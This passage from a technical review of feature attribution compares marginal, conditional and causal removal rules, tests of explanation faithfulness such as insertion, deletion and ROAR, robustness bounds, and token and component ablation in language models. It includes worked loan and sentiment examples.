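Heskes and colleagues tested causal removal on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., assuming that season affects the weather. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, which had nearly the same temperature, about 13 degrees, and similar predicted rentals. Marginal removal explained both predictions similarly, mostly by temperature, and did not account for 13 degrees being warm for December and cool for October. The asymmetric scores gave most of the credit to season, and causal removal divided it between season and temperature.

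Heskes and colleagues find the division more natural and cite psychological theories of how people assign causes, but acknowledge that user studies still have to test this. The scores also depend on an assumption that the rental data can't confirm. Kumar and colleagues regard the sensitivity of asymmetric scores to such prior knowledge as a serious limitation. Rozenfeld replies that leaving causes out doesn't avoid assumptions, because each removal rule then relies on unstated assumptions of its own.

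### Weighting outputs by how common the input is

The compromise that Yeh and colleagues propose, which gives less influence to outputs for rare inputs, starts from a fixed baseline r and multiplies each output by the probability of the input that produced it (or the density, for continuous features):

v(S) = f(x for S, r for the rest) × p(x for S, r for the rest)

An impossible input has probability zero, so the model's output for it has no effect. In the exact-copies example with a baseline of (0,0), only the full set of features has a nonzero value, 10 × 0.5 = 5. Each feature then gets 2.5 in all three models, as under conditional removal.

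Yeh and colleagues prove that this is the only value function that satisfies a set of axioms covering f and p together. Their version of the dummy axiom applies only to features that affect neither the model's output nor the probability of the input, and it requires those features to have no effect on v. Their robustness axiom requires v to be similar for two models that differ only on rare inputs. Conditional removal violates the robustness axiom because, when the kept values are rare, v depends entirely on the model's outputs for rare inputs.

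In the original loan data, the compromise gives the applicant these values:

| Kept features | Input | Output × probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 × 0.4 = 0 |
| Income | (1, 0) | 10 × 0.1 = 1 |
| Home ownership | (0, 1) | 0 × 0.1 = 0 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 10 × 0.4 = 4 |

Income scores 2.5 and home ownership scores 1.5. Home ownership gets credit because applicants with high incomes are four times as common among home owners as among others. The two scores add up to 4, although the applicant's loan score is 10 higher than the baseline's, because they explain the loan score multiplied by the probability of the input. That product is harder to use for someone who asked about the loan score.

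In Yeh and colleagues' census experiment, the compromise behaved as its axioms imply, and its score for sex fell only slightly between the two networks. It can also take less preparation time than conditional removal. On a subset of ImageNet photographs, the classifier it uses to estimate how common an input is took 74 seconds to train, while the surrogate model for conditional removal took 2,976 seconds.

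### Recent positions

Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, calls each rule "the right answer to a different question". He recommends marginal removal for finding out what a model has learned and causal removal for planning or scientific discovery. He recommends conditional removal when impossible inputs would be a problem and causal relationships are unknown or don't apply, as in image classification.

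One of his examples shows why it can still be hard to match a rule to a purpose. He trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a system that some American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Among high-risk defendants, race had a higher score under causal removal than under marginal removal, because he assumed that race affects other features, such as the number of previous offences. He considers marginal removal best suited to the audit, since the auditor wants to know what patterns the algorithm learned. But an auditor worried about proxies for race would have good reason to look at the indirect effects that marginal removal leaves out.

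Rozenfeld rejects conditional removal altogether. He points out that with two features, conditional scores are the average of two asymmetric explanations with opposite causal directions. In the loan example, one assumes income causes ownership and gives (5, 0), while the other assumes ownership causes income and gives (2, 3). Their average is (3.5, 1.5). He concludes that conditional removal treats correlation as causation and is "fundamentally unsound". He sees the impossible inputs that marginal removal creates as a practical problem that researchers can at least partly fix.

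The arithmetic is correct, but it follows from the definition of the Shapley value, which averages over both orders. Adding home ownership before income implies a causal claim only if v(2) = 8 describes what would happen if someone gave people homes. The value 8 is the right prediction for a person known to own a home, whatever the causes are. Rozenfeld's objection therefore applies to readers who interpret conditional scores as effects, which is an easy mistake.

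Other researchers treat the matter as settled in favor of conditional removal. Olsen and Christensen wrote in 2026 that the conditional version "has become standard" in explanations based on Shapley values, and they left marginal scores out of their study. Yet KernelExplainer in the SHAP software uses marginal removal, so many of the scores people compute in practice are marginal.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask when editing a model's inputs also tells us about causes in the world. They measure the average change in the output when one yes-or-no feature switches from 0 to 1 and the others keep their values. They prove that this change is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that four conditions hold:

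- the data contain every relevant variable;
- no feature is an effect of the outcome;
- the model reproduces the true probabilities exactly;
- the statistical dependencies in the data match the causal structure.

Under these conditions, a feature the model doesn't respond to isn't a direct cause, but it may be an indirect one. The conditions are strict. Cheng and colleagues give the example of ice cream sales, which help to predict drownings but don't cause them. A model that lacks the real causes may respond to ice cream sales. Two features that are exact copies break the last condition, because each makes the other redundant for prediction, whichever is the cause.

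## How far explanations agree, and how tests of explanations favour one removal rule

The dispute over unused features matters in practice only where removal rules give different scores on real data. Covert and colleagues measured these differences on the census data they had used to compare surrogates with separate models. They combined six removal rules with five summaries to make 30 explanation methods, and applied them all to the same tree ensemble's predictions for 256 people. For pairs of methods that differed in a single choice, they measured the average distance between the two lists of scores.

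Default values and uniform draws gave explanations unlike those from all the other rules, including the separate models. The default was a feature's average, or its most common value if the feature was a category. The surrogate's explanations were closest to those from the separate models. Marginal removal and QII's separate draws gave nearly the same explanations.

Covert and colleagues suggest that the marginal rules agree because the features are only weakly dependent, or because the model doesn't capture the dependence. The loan example shows how marginal and conditional removal give similar scores when dependence is weak. Suppose half of the applicants have a high income, half own a home, and the two features have correlation r. Home owners then have an average loan score of 5 + 5r, so conditional removal gives the applicant (1,1) a score of 5 − 2.5r for income and 2.5r for home ownership.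 With r = 0.6 these are 3.5 and 1.5, as before. With r = 0.1 they are 4.75 and 0.25, close to the marginal scores of 5 and 0.

The agreement between marginal removal and QII is weaker evidence that the features are independent than it seems, because the two rules agree however correlated the features are if the model has no interactions. Dependence between the census features probably did matter, since marginal removal was usually further from the separate models than the surrogate was.

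Default values and uniform draws can differ from the other rules even when features are independent, because both discard each feature's own distribution. For example, a uniform draw makes an age of 85 as likely as an age of 40.

The choice of summary also affected the scores. RISE's average over the sets that keep a feature gave very different scores from every other summary. Shapley values were fairly close to leave-one-out scores and about as close to Banzhaf values, which average a feature's change to v over all sets with equal weight.

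### Insertion and deletion tests

When explanations disagree, nobody has a list of correct scores to check them against. Researchers therefore often test whether the features with the highest scores control the output. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, describe the two most common tests for images, which work as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their importance scores.
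2. For the deletion test, remove the highest-ranked pixels first, a few at a time. For the insertion test, start with every pixel removed and restore the highest-ranked ones first.
3. After each step, record the probability that the classifier gives to the class being explained.
4. Average the recorded probabilities, which gives the area under the curve.

A good explanation has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. But removing pixels in step 2 requires a removal rule, and the choice of rule can determine which explanation scores best.

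Suppose a lender's model scores applicants as 6 × x1 + 5 × x2, where x1 is 1 for a high income, x2 is 1 for owning a home, and each is otherwise 0. An applicant with both scores 11. If the deletion test replaces removed features with zeros, removing income first lowers the score to 5 and removing home ownership first lowers it to 6, so an explanation that ranks income first does better on the test. Now suppose nine in ten applicants have a high income, one in ten owns a home, and the test replaces removed features with their averages. Removing income first lowers the score only to 10.4, while removing home ownership first lowers it to 6.5, so an explanation that ranks home ownership first does better.

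Covert and colleagues demonstrated the effect by running the deletion test on 100 handwritten digits with three ways of removing pixels. They recorded the classifier's loss instead of its probability, so higher scores are better. All the explanations in this table use Shapley values.

| How the test removes pixels | Explanations using zeros | Explanations using marginal removal | Explanations using a surrogate |
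|---|---|---|---|
| Sets them to zero | 10.286 | 6.797 | 4.443 |
| Uses the surrogate | 0.466 | 1.451 | 3.151 |
| Uses a model trained with hidden inputs | 0.690 | 1.781 | 3.728 |

Explanations that use zeros score more than twice as high as surrogate explanations when the test also uses zeros, but less than a sixth as high when the test uses the surrogate. Tests of language models have the same problem. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that, in theory, no method should outscore Value Zeroing on such tests if they measure changes in probability, because Value Zeroing directly measures the effect of zeroing features.

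An explanation that uses the same removal rule as a test doesn't always score best on it. In the insertion test with zeros, where lower is better, marginal explanations scored 0.125 and explanations using zeros scored 0.134. The method used to summarise each feature's influence can also cancel the advantage of a shared rule. When leave-one-out scores replaced Shapley values, surrogate explanations scored only 0.426 in the deletion test that used the surrogate, while marginal ones scored 0.875. A surrogate can infer one missing pixel from its neighbours, so removing pixels one at a time produces scores that are mostly noise.

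The losses also differ in size between the tests. A classifier that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of about 2.3. An average loss of 10.286 means the classifier often became confident in a wrong digit as pixels turned black. The losses of the models built for missing inputs exceeded 2.3 by much less. They exceeded it at all because removing selected strokes can make one digit look like another.

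A model trained with hidden inputs, which none of the explanations used, ranks the removal rules in the same order as the surrogate does, with similar gaps between their scores. If the original classifier is accurate, both models approximate conditional removal, so both tests favour explanations that do the same. The two results are therefore not independent evidence for surrogate explanations. Covert and colleagues add that the model trained with hidden inputs measures how much information the chosen pixels carry, not how the original classifier works.

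### Replacements that erase information and replacements that look natural

If every test needs a removal rule, one that suits all explanations would help. *Back to the Baseline* tested 11 replacements for removed pixels, including fixed colours, noise and shuffled pixels, on a ResNet-50 classifier of ImageNet photographs. It compared more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 pictures, and their ranking in the deletion test changed greatly depending on the replacement.

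The paper proves that this can happen even in a linear model. If the test sets pixels to zero, removing a pixel lowers the output by the pixel's coefficient times its value. Occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients all rank pixels by this product and get the best possible deletion score. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel, the average change depends only on the coefficient. Saliency and SmoothGrad, which score a pixel by how steeply the output changes with it, then perform best.

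Insertion rankings were much more stable, but the paper attributes this to a problem with the test. The insertion test starts from a picture made entirely of replacement pixels, and about 80% of its score came from pictures unlike the training data. In the deletion test, about 80% of the score came from pictures still close to that data. An explanation can therefore score well on insertion by quickly making an unusual picture resemble the training data, whichever replacement the test uses.

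A good replacement should remove information without making the picture unnatural. The paper measured information removal by how far the classifier's logits shrank, and unnaturalness by the altered picture's distance from the nearest training picture in the classifier's internal representation. None of the existing replacements did well on both measures, and those that removed more information also produced less natural pictures.

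Replacing a removed feature with realistic content can restore the evidence that was meant to be removed. Suppose a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A generative model asked to replace the snow will probably paint more snow.

Tests of replacements can apparently be as biased as tests of explanations. The paper's own replacement, an image optimised to produce zeros in the classifier's last internal layer, achieved a better balance than the existing replacements. But the comparison favours it, because the paper uses the logits to measure removed information, and driving that layer to zero also shrinks the logits.

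### Retraining after removal

Another approach accepts unnatural pictures but trains a new classifier to deal with them. Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call their version ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Score the pixels of every training and test picture with the explanation method.
2. In each picture, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
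3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures, and repeat the training five times to average out chance.

A larger drop in accuracy counts in favour of the explanation. The researchers also remove random pixels for comparison.

The comparison with random pixels shows why retraining matters. Removing a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet pictures cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's failure therefore came from unfamiliar inputs, since the remaining pixels still carried enough information for fairly good predictions.

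Sara Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, with the useless features first. Without retraining, removing the top-ranked features quickly reduced accuracy, which made the ranking look reasonable. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

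On three collections of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random removal under ROAR, and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of a picture, did far better than random removal. The first three methods appeared to work when the model was not retrained after removal.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls ROAR "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria" because it controls for the change in the data, but notes that the computation it requires has restricted it to small-scale use. A deeper limitation is that ROAR measures what a new model can still learn rather than what the original model uses. Suppose again that a lender uses 10 × x1 while the true profit on a loan is 10 × x2. An explanation that correctly names income gets a worse ROAR score than one that wrongly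 names home ownership, because a new model can predict profit perfectly from home ownership without income. ROAR can also miss the importance of two features that are exact copies, because accuracy may not fall until both are removed.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the answer. If an explanation outlines a bird and ROAR greys out the outlined area, the new network can recognise the bird from the grey silhouette. L2X's predictor similarly learned to infer the answer from which pixels were chosen. EVAL-X is one remedy. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes another, ROAD, which fills the gaps with noisy estimates from surrounding pixels so that their shape is harder to see.

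Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR also rewards blurry explanations. On bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing a single random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%. Neither removal uses information about a model, but scattered pixels are easier to reconstruct from their neighbours than a large block.

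Blurring the maps produced by real explanation methods improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. The blurring used neither the picture nor the model, so it couldn't add information about the model. A better score therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is more informative.

Song and colleagues give a simple example in which a label equals the first of two independent yes-or-no features, and an explanation highlights one feature or the other depending on the model. Changing the explanation to always highlight the first feature improves its ROAR score, even though it then gives no information about the model.

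Retraining is easier to defend when the goal is to select a small set of informative features, because the new models test how well a ranking does that. Covert and colleagues used several methods to rank 100 genes by how much they helped to identify breast cancer subtypes in 510 patients. Most methods ranked ESR1 first. The researchers then trained new models on the top 1 to 20 genes from each ranking, and the ranking that combined a surrogate with Shapley values did best overall.

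### Explanations trained to pass the tests

Researchers have also started training explanation methods directly on insertion and deletion scores. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a small network, Ra-NEM, to rank the pixels of any picture. Each training step picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. It then adjusts Ra-NEM so that the unchanged classifier gives a higher probability to its original answer.

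On 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four classifiers, the average difference between insertion and deletion scores was 0.494 for Ra-NEM, 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. Ra-NEM took 0.004 seconds to produce an explanation, while RISE took 12.8 seconds. Ra-NEM came first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, an older convolutional network, where RISE came first.

Møller and colleagues then changed how the test replaced pixels for one classifier, ConvNeXt.

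| Replacement in the test | RISE | Integrated gradients | Ra-NEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.266 | 0.138 | 0.429 |
| Zeros | 0.267 | 0.191 | 0.466 |
| Blur | 0.198 | 0.160 | 0.261 |

The order of the three methods stayed the same, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE fell from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blur. Ra-NEM was trained with all three replacements, so the table doesn't show how well it would perform with a new one.

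Schinagl and colleagues had published a similar method, AHA, earlier in 2026. For a vision transformer, AHA's insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.473, or 0.527 after three further optimisation steps on each picture, compared with 0.496 for the best competing method. The researchers averaged the results over black, grey and blurred replacements, and acknowledge that these tests are sensitive to the choice of replacement.

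High scores on such tests can be misleading. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimised explanations for the insertion test alone, with no other constraint. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, these explanations had an insertion score of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best standard method, but their deletion score was the worst of all the methods tested.

They then switched off the internal channels that had supported the classifier's original prediction. The optimised explanations kept about 80% of their insertion score, while the other methods kept between 36% and 46%. The classifier was apparently reaching the same answer through different channels. Starting from an all-black picture, the optimiser could also make convolutional networks predict a requested class in 93% to 100% of cases, just by choosing which pixels to replace.

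Constraining the classifier's internal activations to stay near their original values reduced this rate to 0.1% on ResNet-50, with an insertion score of 0.590. But the check on internal channels needs its own removal rule. Zhang and McMillan set the channels to zero, which they acknowledge can create unnatural internal states. They found that using average values instead could give ratios above one.

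The 2026 methods take some precautions against such tricks. AHA ranks blocks of pixels instead of single pixels during training, and Ra-NEM trains on deletion as well as insertion. These measures make a single test harder to exploit, but the scores still mainly show that an explanation does well at what its training rewarded.

### Stability under small changes

Explanations can also disagree with themselves when the input or the model changes slightly. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove limits on how far the scores can move. For a change in the input, the limit is

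change in scores ≤ 2√d × g × change in input

where d is the number of features and both changes are Euclidean distances. The formula holds for Shapley values, Banzhaf values and leave-one-out scores. The factor g depends on the removal rule:

| Removal rule | g |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline or marginal removal | L |
| Conditional removal | L + 2BM |

L is the most the model's output can change per unit of change in the input, and B is the largest absolute value the output can have. M limits how fast the distribution of the removed features can change as the kept values change. Conditional removal needs M because changing a kept value changes both the model's input and the cases being averaged.

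The bound therefore requires an assumption that may fail for every finite M. Suppose a lender's model is 10 × x2, where x2 is 1 for home owners and 0 for everyone else. Half of the applicants earn more than $50,000, and 90% of that half own a home, compared with 10% of the other half. If a home owner's income rises from $49,999 to $50,001, the partial prediction from income alone jumps from 1 to 9. Income's conditional Shapley value moves from −2 to 2, although the model ignores income and the loan score stays at 10. Under marginal removal, income's Shapley value is zero before and after the rise.

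For normally distributed features the assumption holds unless some feature is an exact linear combination of the others. With two features that have a standard deviation of 1 and a positive correlation r, the formula that Lin and colleagues derive becomes

M = ½ √(2r / (1 − r²))

This gives 0 for independent features, 0.68 for r = 0.6, 1.54 for r = 0.9 and 5.0 for r = 0.99.

A test of the bound used a logistic regression with four features, two of them correlated. The largest changes in the scores stayed below the bounds. These changes were greater under conditional removal than under the other two rules, and grew with the correlation. The bounds were much too loose, however. With a perfect correlation, the bound for conditional removal is infinite, while the observed changes were moderate.

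Since L appears in every version of the bound, a smoother model should have more stable explanations. Lin and colleagues trained networks to predict wine quality and recognise handwritten digits, using increasing amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Stronger weight decay made the Shapley values more stable under all three removal rules on the wine data, and with two fixed baselines on the digits. On ImageNet photographs, the strongest penalties also reduced accuracy.

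For a change in the model, conditional removal has the better guarantee:

change in scores ≤ 2√d × largest difference between the two models' outputs

Only inputs that can occur count towards the largest difference under conditional removal, while all inputs count under a fixed baseline or marginal removal. This is why, when income and home ownership always coincided, the models 10 × x1 and 10 × x2 had identical conditional scores but different marginal ones.

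The guarantee depends on the largest difference across all possible cases. For networks like the two that Yeh and colleagues compared, a large difference on a single possible case would therefore make the limit useless, even if the networks agreed on most others.

Lin and colleagues tested the bound on two logistic regressions with coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1). When the first two features were identical, conditional removal gave the two models almost the same Shapley values, while the other rules gave them very different ones. This advantage shrank as the correlation between the features fell, because the models then gave different outputs for more real cases.

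## Absent words and absent internal components in language models

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To measure what one word contributes, a researcher has to decide what the model receives in its place. For example, a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative might receive the sentence "The film is not good". The table shows four ways to remove "not".

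| Method | What the classifier receives | Closest removal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the token | "The film is good" | None, since "good" also moves up one position |
| Put a mask or padding token in its place | A marked gap between "is" and "good" | Fixed baseline |
| Block attention to it | All five words, but the others can't draw information from "not" | Dropping an image patch |
| Fill the gap with plausible words | "The film is very good", "The film is not good" and so on | Conditional removal |

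Suppose the classifier gives "The film is not good" a 0.95 probability of being negative, and gives both "The film is good" and "The film is very good" a probability of 0.05. Deleting "not" then gives it a leave-one-out score of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. But the shorter sentence is a complete review with the opposite meaning, so the score compares two opinions rather than a known word with an unknown one. If a second language model instead fills the gap with "very" 70% of the time and "not" 30% of the time, the average prediction is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.32, and the score falls to 0.63. Deleting "good" leaves "The film is not", so the score for "good" also depends on how the classifier handles an incomplete sentence.

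Lu found that plausible replacement words can also introduce sentiment. In one case, replacing "plot" with "practice" in "plot is fun but brief" raised the probability of a negative review from 0.03 to 0.51.

### Training models to expect gaps

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) made an early comparison of these methods in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They trained BERT and RoBERTa to classify film reviews and pairs of sentences, using ten random seeds for each combination of model and task. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy, taking a larger drop as a sign of inputs less like the training data.

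Blocking attention and using a mask token were the two best methods, and the better one beat the third-best by up to 5.5 percentage points. Replacing a token's internal representation with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than using the mask token on film reviews. BERT and RoBERTa had learned to predict masked words before this training, which probably helped.

Averaging over plausible words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. This is surprising because an exact conditional average of a nearly optimal classifier would give nearly the best possible predictions from the remaining words. The generated words probably gave a poor estimate of that average, so the result is stronger evidence against this way of filling gaps than against conditional removal itself.

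Hase and colleagues also explain why masking a word can produce a misleading explanation. Suppose someone trains BERT to rate the sentiment of single words and explains each rating by masking the word. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment data. Random starting weights and training settings largely determine that output, but readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

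Their remedy, a form of training with hidden inputs, adds a copy of each training text that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This improved accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between removal methods, but it lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. It also made many explanations look worse. On one dataset of yes-or-no questions, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the standard model's confidence by 52 points but the retrained model's by only 36. Hase and colleagues infer that the test had been too easy because unfamiliar text can push a model's confidence to an extreme.

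### Which parts of a prompt produced an answer

More recent work applies removal to prompts, which may contain long documents. Context attribution scores each part of a prompt by how much it contributed to the model's response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also defines thought attribution, which scores the reasoning sentences a model writes before its final answer.

*SelfCite* (2025) describes a widely used method, ContextCite, which applies LIME's procedure to sentences. ContextCite deletes random sets of sentences from the context and records the probability the model assigns to its original response after each deletion. It then fits a Lasso regression to predict the response's log-odds based on which sentences were present, and uses each sentence's coefficient as its score.

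Other methods change the quantity they measure. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) deletes one retrieved sentence at a time and measures how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens move. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a token by

log [P(response given the whole prompt) / P(response given the other tokens)]

A token that raises the probability of the response from 0.1 to 0.4 has a score of log(0.4/0.1) = log 4, or about 1.4. By the rules of probability, the denominator is an average over the values the token could have had, given the other tokens, so the definition amounts to conditional removal.

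Computing every leave-one-out score exactly takes one run per token or sentence. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) gives an algorithm that estimates all of them to within ε, using a number of runs proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε. That number doesn't grow with the length of the prompt, but the proof assumes the model has a property called stability.

A model keeps what it learned in training even when a passage is deleted from its prompt. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) examines how this affects attribution scores, using 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each question has a context that combines three passages from a collection later used to fine-tune the model and three from a collection held back from fine-tuning. The paper tests four attribution methods on three models, before and after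 fine-tuning.

The rankings changed a great deal after fine-tuning. Agreement between the rankings before and after was 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Scores also shifted downwards in the three methods that use the probability of the response. When the researchers used the scores to guess which passages the model had trained on, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

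Trinh and colleagues count this lower score as a failure because they want a passage that supports the answer to keep its credit. But the lower score can be correct if the goal is to measure the effect of deleting the passage. The prompt and the model's weights hold two copies of the same information, as in "1 OR 1", so removing one copy changes little. Passages can also duplicate one another. On the largest model before fine-tuning, the passage that ContextCite ranked first recovered 57% of the accuracy gained from the whole context when used alone, but removing it lost only 7% of that gain.

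A model can also reconstruct missing text from what remains. In the sequence "2, 4, 6, _, 10", for example, it can infer the missing 8 from the other numbers. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled words in prompts for five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models often still answered correctly, as did small transformers that Garg and Beck had trained only on intact number sequences.

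To find where a language model recovers missing content, researchers ran a model on a damaged input and inserted internal values from the intact input at some positions. In the first layer of a ten-layer model, these values had about 20 times as much effect at damaged positions as at intact ones. A few layers later, they had more effect at the intact positions. A word's deletion score can therefore be low because the model recovered its content from the surrounding text.

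### Replacing the output of an internal component

Researchers also remove parts of the network itself, which is called ablation. The part may be a neuron, which outputs a single number; an attention head, which moves information between token positions; or a learned feature, which is a pattern that a second network has extracted from the model's internal values. The rest of the network still requires an input where the removed part's output was, so researchers must replace that output with another value.

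Let A(x) be a component's output for the input x. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the usual replacements with a new one, optimal ablation, which uses the constant

a* = the value a that minimises E[loss(model's output with A set to a, model's original output)]

where E is the average over inputs from the task under study. In practice, they start from the component's mean and adjust it by gradient descent. Each replacement resembles a removal rule for inputs, but none matches exactly.

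| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | Closest rule for inputs | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Baseline of zeros | The component may never output zero |
| Mean | Average of A over the data | Mean baseline | Little, but it isn't marginal removal, which averages the model's outputs |
| Resampling | A(x′) for a random input x′ | Marginal removal | Li and Janson average the loss over draws, not the output |
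| Counterfactual | A for an edited version of x | Conditional removal | A researcher decides what the edit preserves |
| Optimal | a* | Baseline learned from the model | The constant minimises a loss and isn't an average over data |

Conditional removal has no exact counterpart inside a network. A component computes its output from the outputs of earlier components, so conditioning on those outputs would give back the original value and remove nothing.

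The replacements can produce very different errors. Suppose a component outputs 9 for half of all prompts and 11 for the rest, and the model returns this number as its answer. The average squared error is 101 with zero ablation, 2 with resampling, and 1 with mean or optimal ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the gap by splitting a component's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

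Now suppose that later layers turn both 9 and 11 into an answer of 0 but would turn 10, a value that never occurs, into 5. The component's variation doesn't affect the answer, so resampling and optimal ablation correctly give an error of 0. Mean ablation inserts 10 and gives an error of 25.

Li and Janson call this second kind of damage spoofing, because the replacement gives later layers false or incoherent information. They distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information about x. Optimal ablation has the smallest error of all replacements that don't depend on x, because the error from a random replacement is an average of the errors from constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest of them.

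### When the replacement changes what looks important

Li and Janson compared the replacements on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They used indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Anna gave the bag to" with "Tom". For counterfactual ablation, the edited sentence contains different names. They removed each attention head and each MLP block (a layer of neurons) in turn, then ranked these components by how much removing each one hurt performance on the task.

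| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal-ablation effect as a share of this effect (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampling | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the typical component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, and Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing. Optimal ablation has the smallest effect by construction, so this isn't evidence that it ranks components correctly. Its agreement with counterfactual ablation is better evidence, although counterfactual ablation depends on how a researcher edits the sentences.

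The choice also affects the search for circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. In the original test of a hand-built circuit for predicting the right name, which used mean ablation, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for that name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the replacement value, the token positions, and whether they ablated components or single connections. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero.

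Miller and colleagues also show that the correct circuit can depend on the replacement value. Their example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs to the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection is left out. Three search algorithms based on resampling recovered the resampling circuit perfectly, but seemed to make mistakes when compared with the zero-ablation circuit.

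The benchmark *MIB* (2025) ran one search method with three replacements and measured how far the resulting circuits departed from the full model. On GPT-2 small, the error was 0.03 with counterfactual ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On Qwen-2.5, the three errors were much closer, between 0.15 and 0.18. The benchmark also used counterfactual ablation to score the circuits, which favours circuits found in the same way.

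More recent evidence suggests that broad conclusions can hold even when the replacement changes. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for six tasks in five language models, then measured how much accuracy fell when they ablated each circuit. Across pairs of tasks, the drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, and 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of neurons. Under both replacements, ablating another task's heads and MLP blocks reduced accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own, while circuits of neurons were more specific to their tasks.

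This agreement is compatible with the disagreement Li and Janson found. Li and Subramani fixed the circuits first and then removed whole sets of components, so they didn't test whether zero and mean ablation would select the same components. The selection of components was less stable than the accuracy drops. Their two methods for choosing heads and MLP blocks produced circuits for the same task that shared, on average, only 23% of their combined components.

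They also tested learned features in one model by setting the features' activity to zero. Most learned features are inactive on any given token, so zero is a less arbitrary value for them than for an attention head. Circuits of features were about as specific to their tasks as circuits of neurons and had roughly a tenth as many members.

Two attempts at the same ablation can give different results. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined existing code that tried to remove one head by zeroing part of an attention layer's output. The layer has already mixed its heads together by that point, so the code removed a bit of many heads. A corrected version zeroed the head before the mixing. On GPT-2 small, the effects from the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

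### Later layers can compensate

Removing an input feature leaves the other features at their observed values, but when a component inside a network is removed, every later component recomputes its output, and the new outputs can offset the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated.

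Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single attention heads. Each component adds its output to a running total, which the model's last step converts into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct token. Without compensation, removing the head would lower the logit by that amount, so they define

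self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Estimating the head's direct contribution from the ablation alone would therefore understate it by 60%.

Part of the repair comes from normalisation, which divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head increases everything else by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no later component has reacted to the change.

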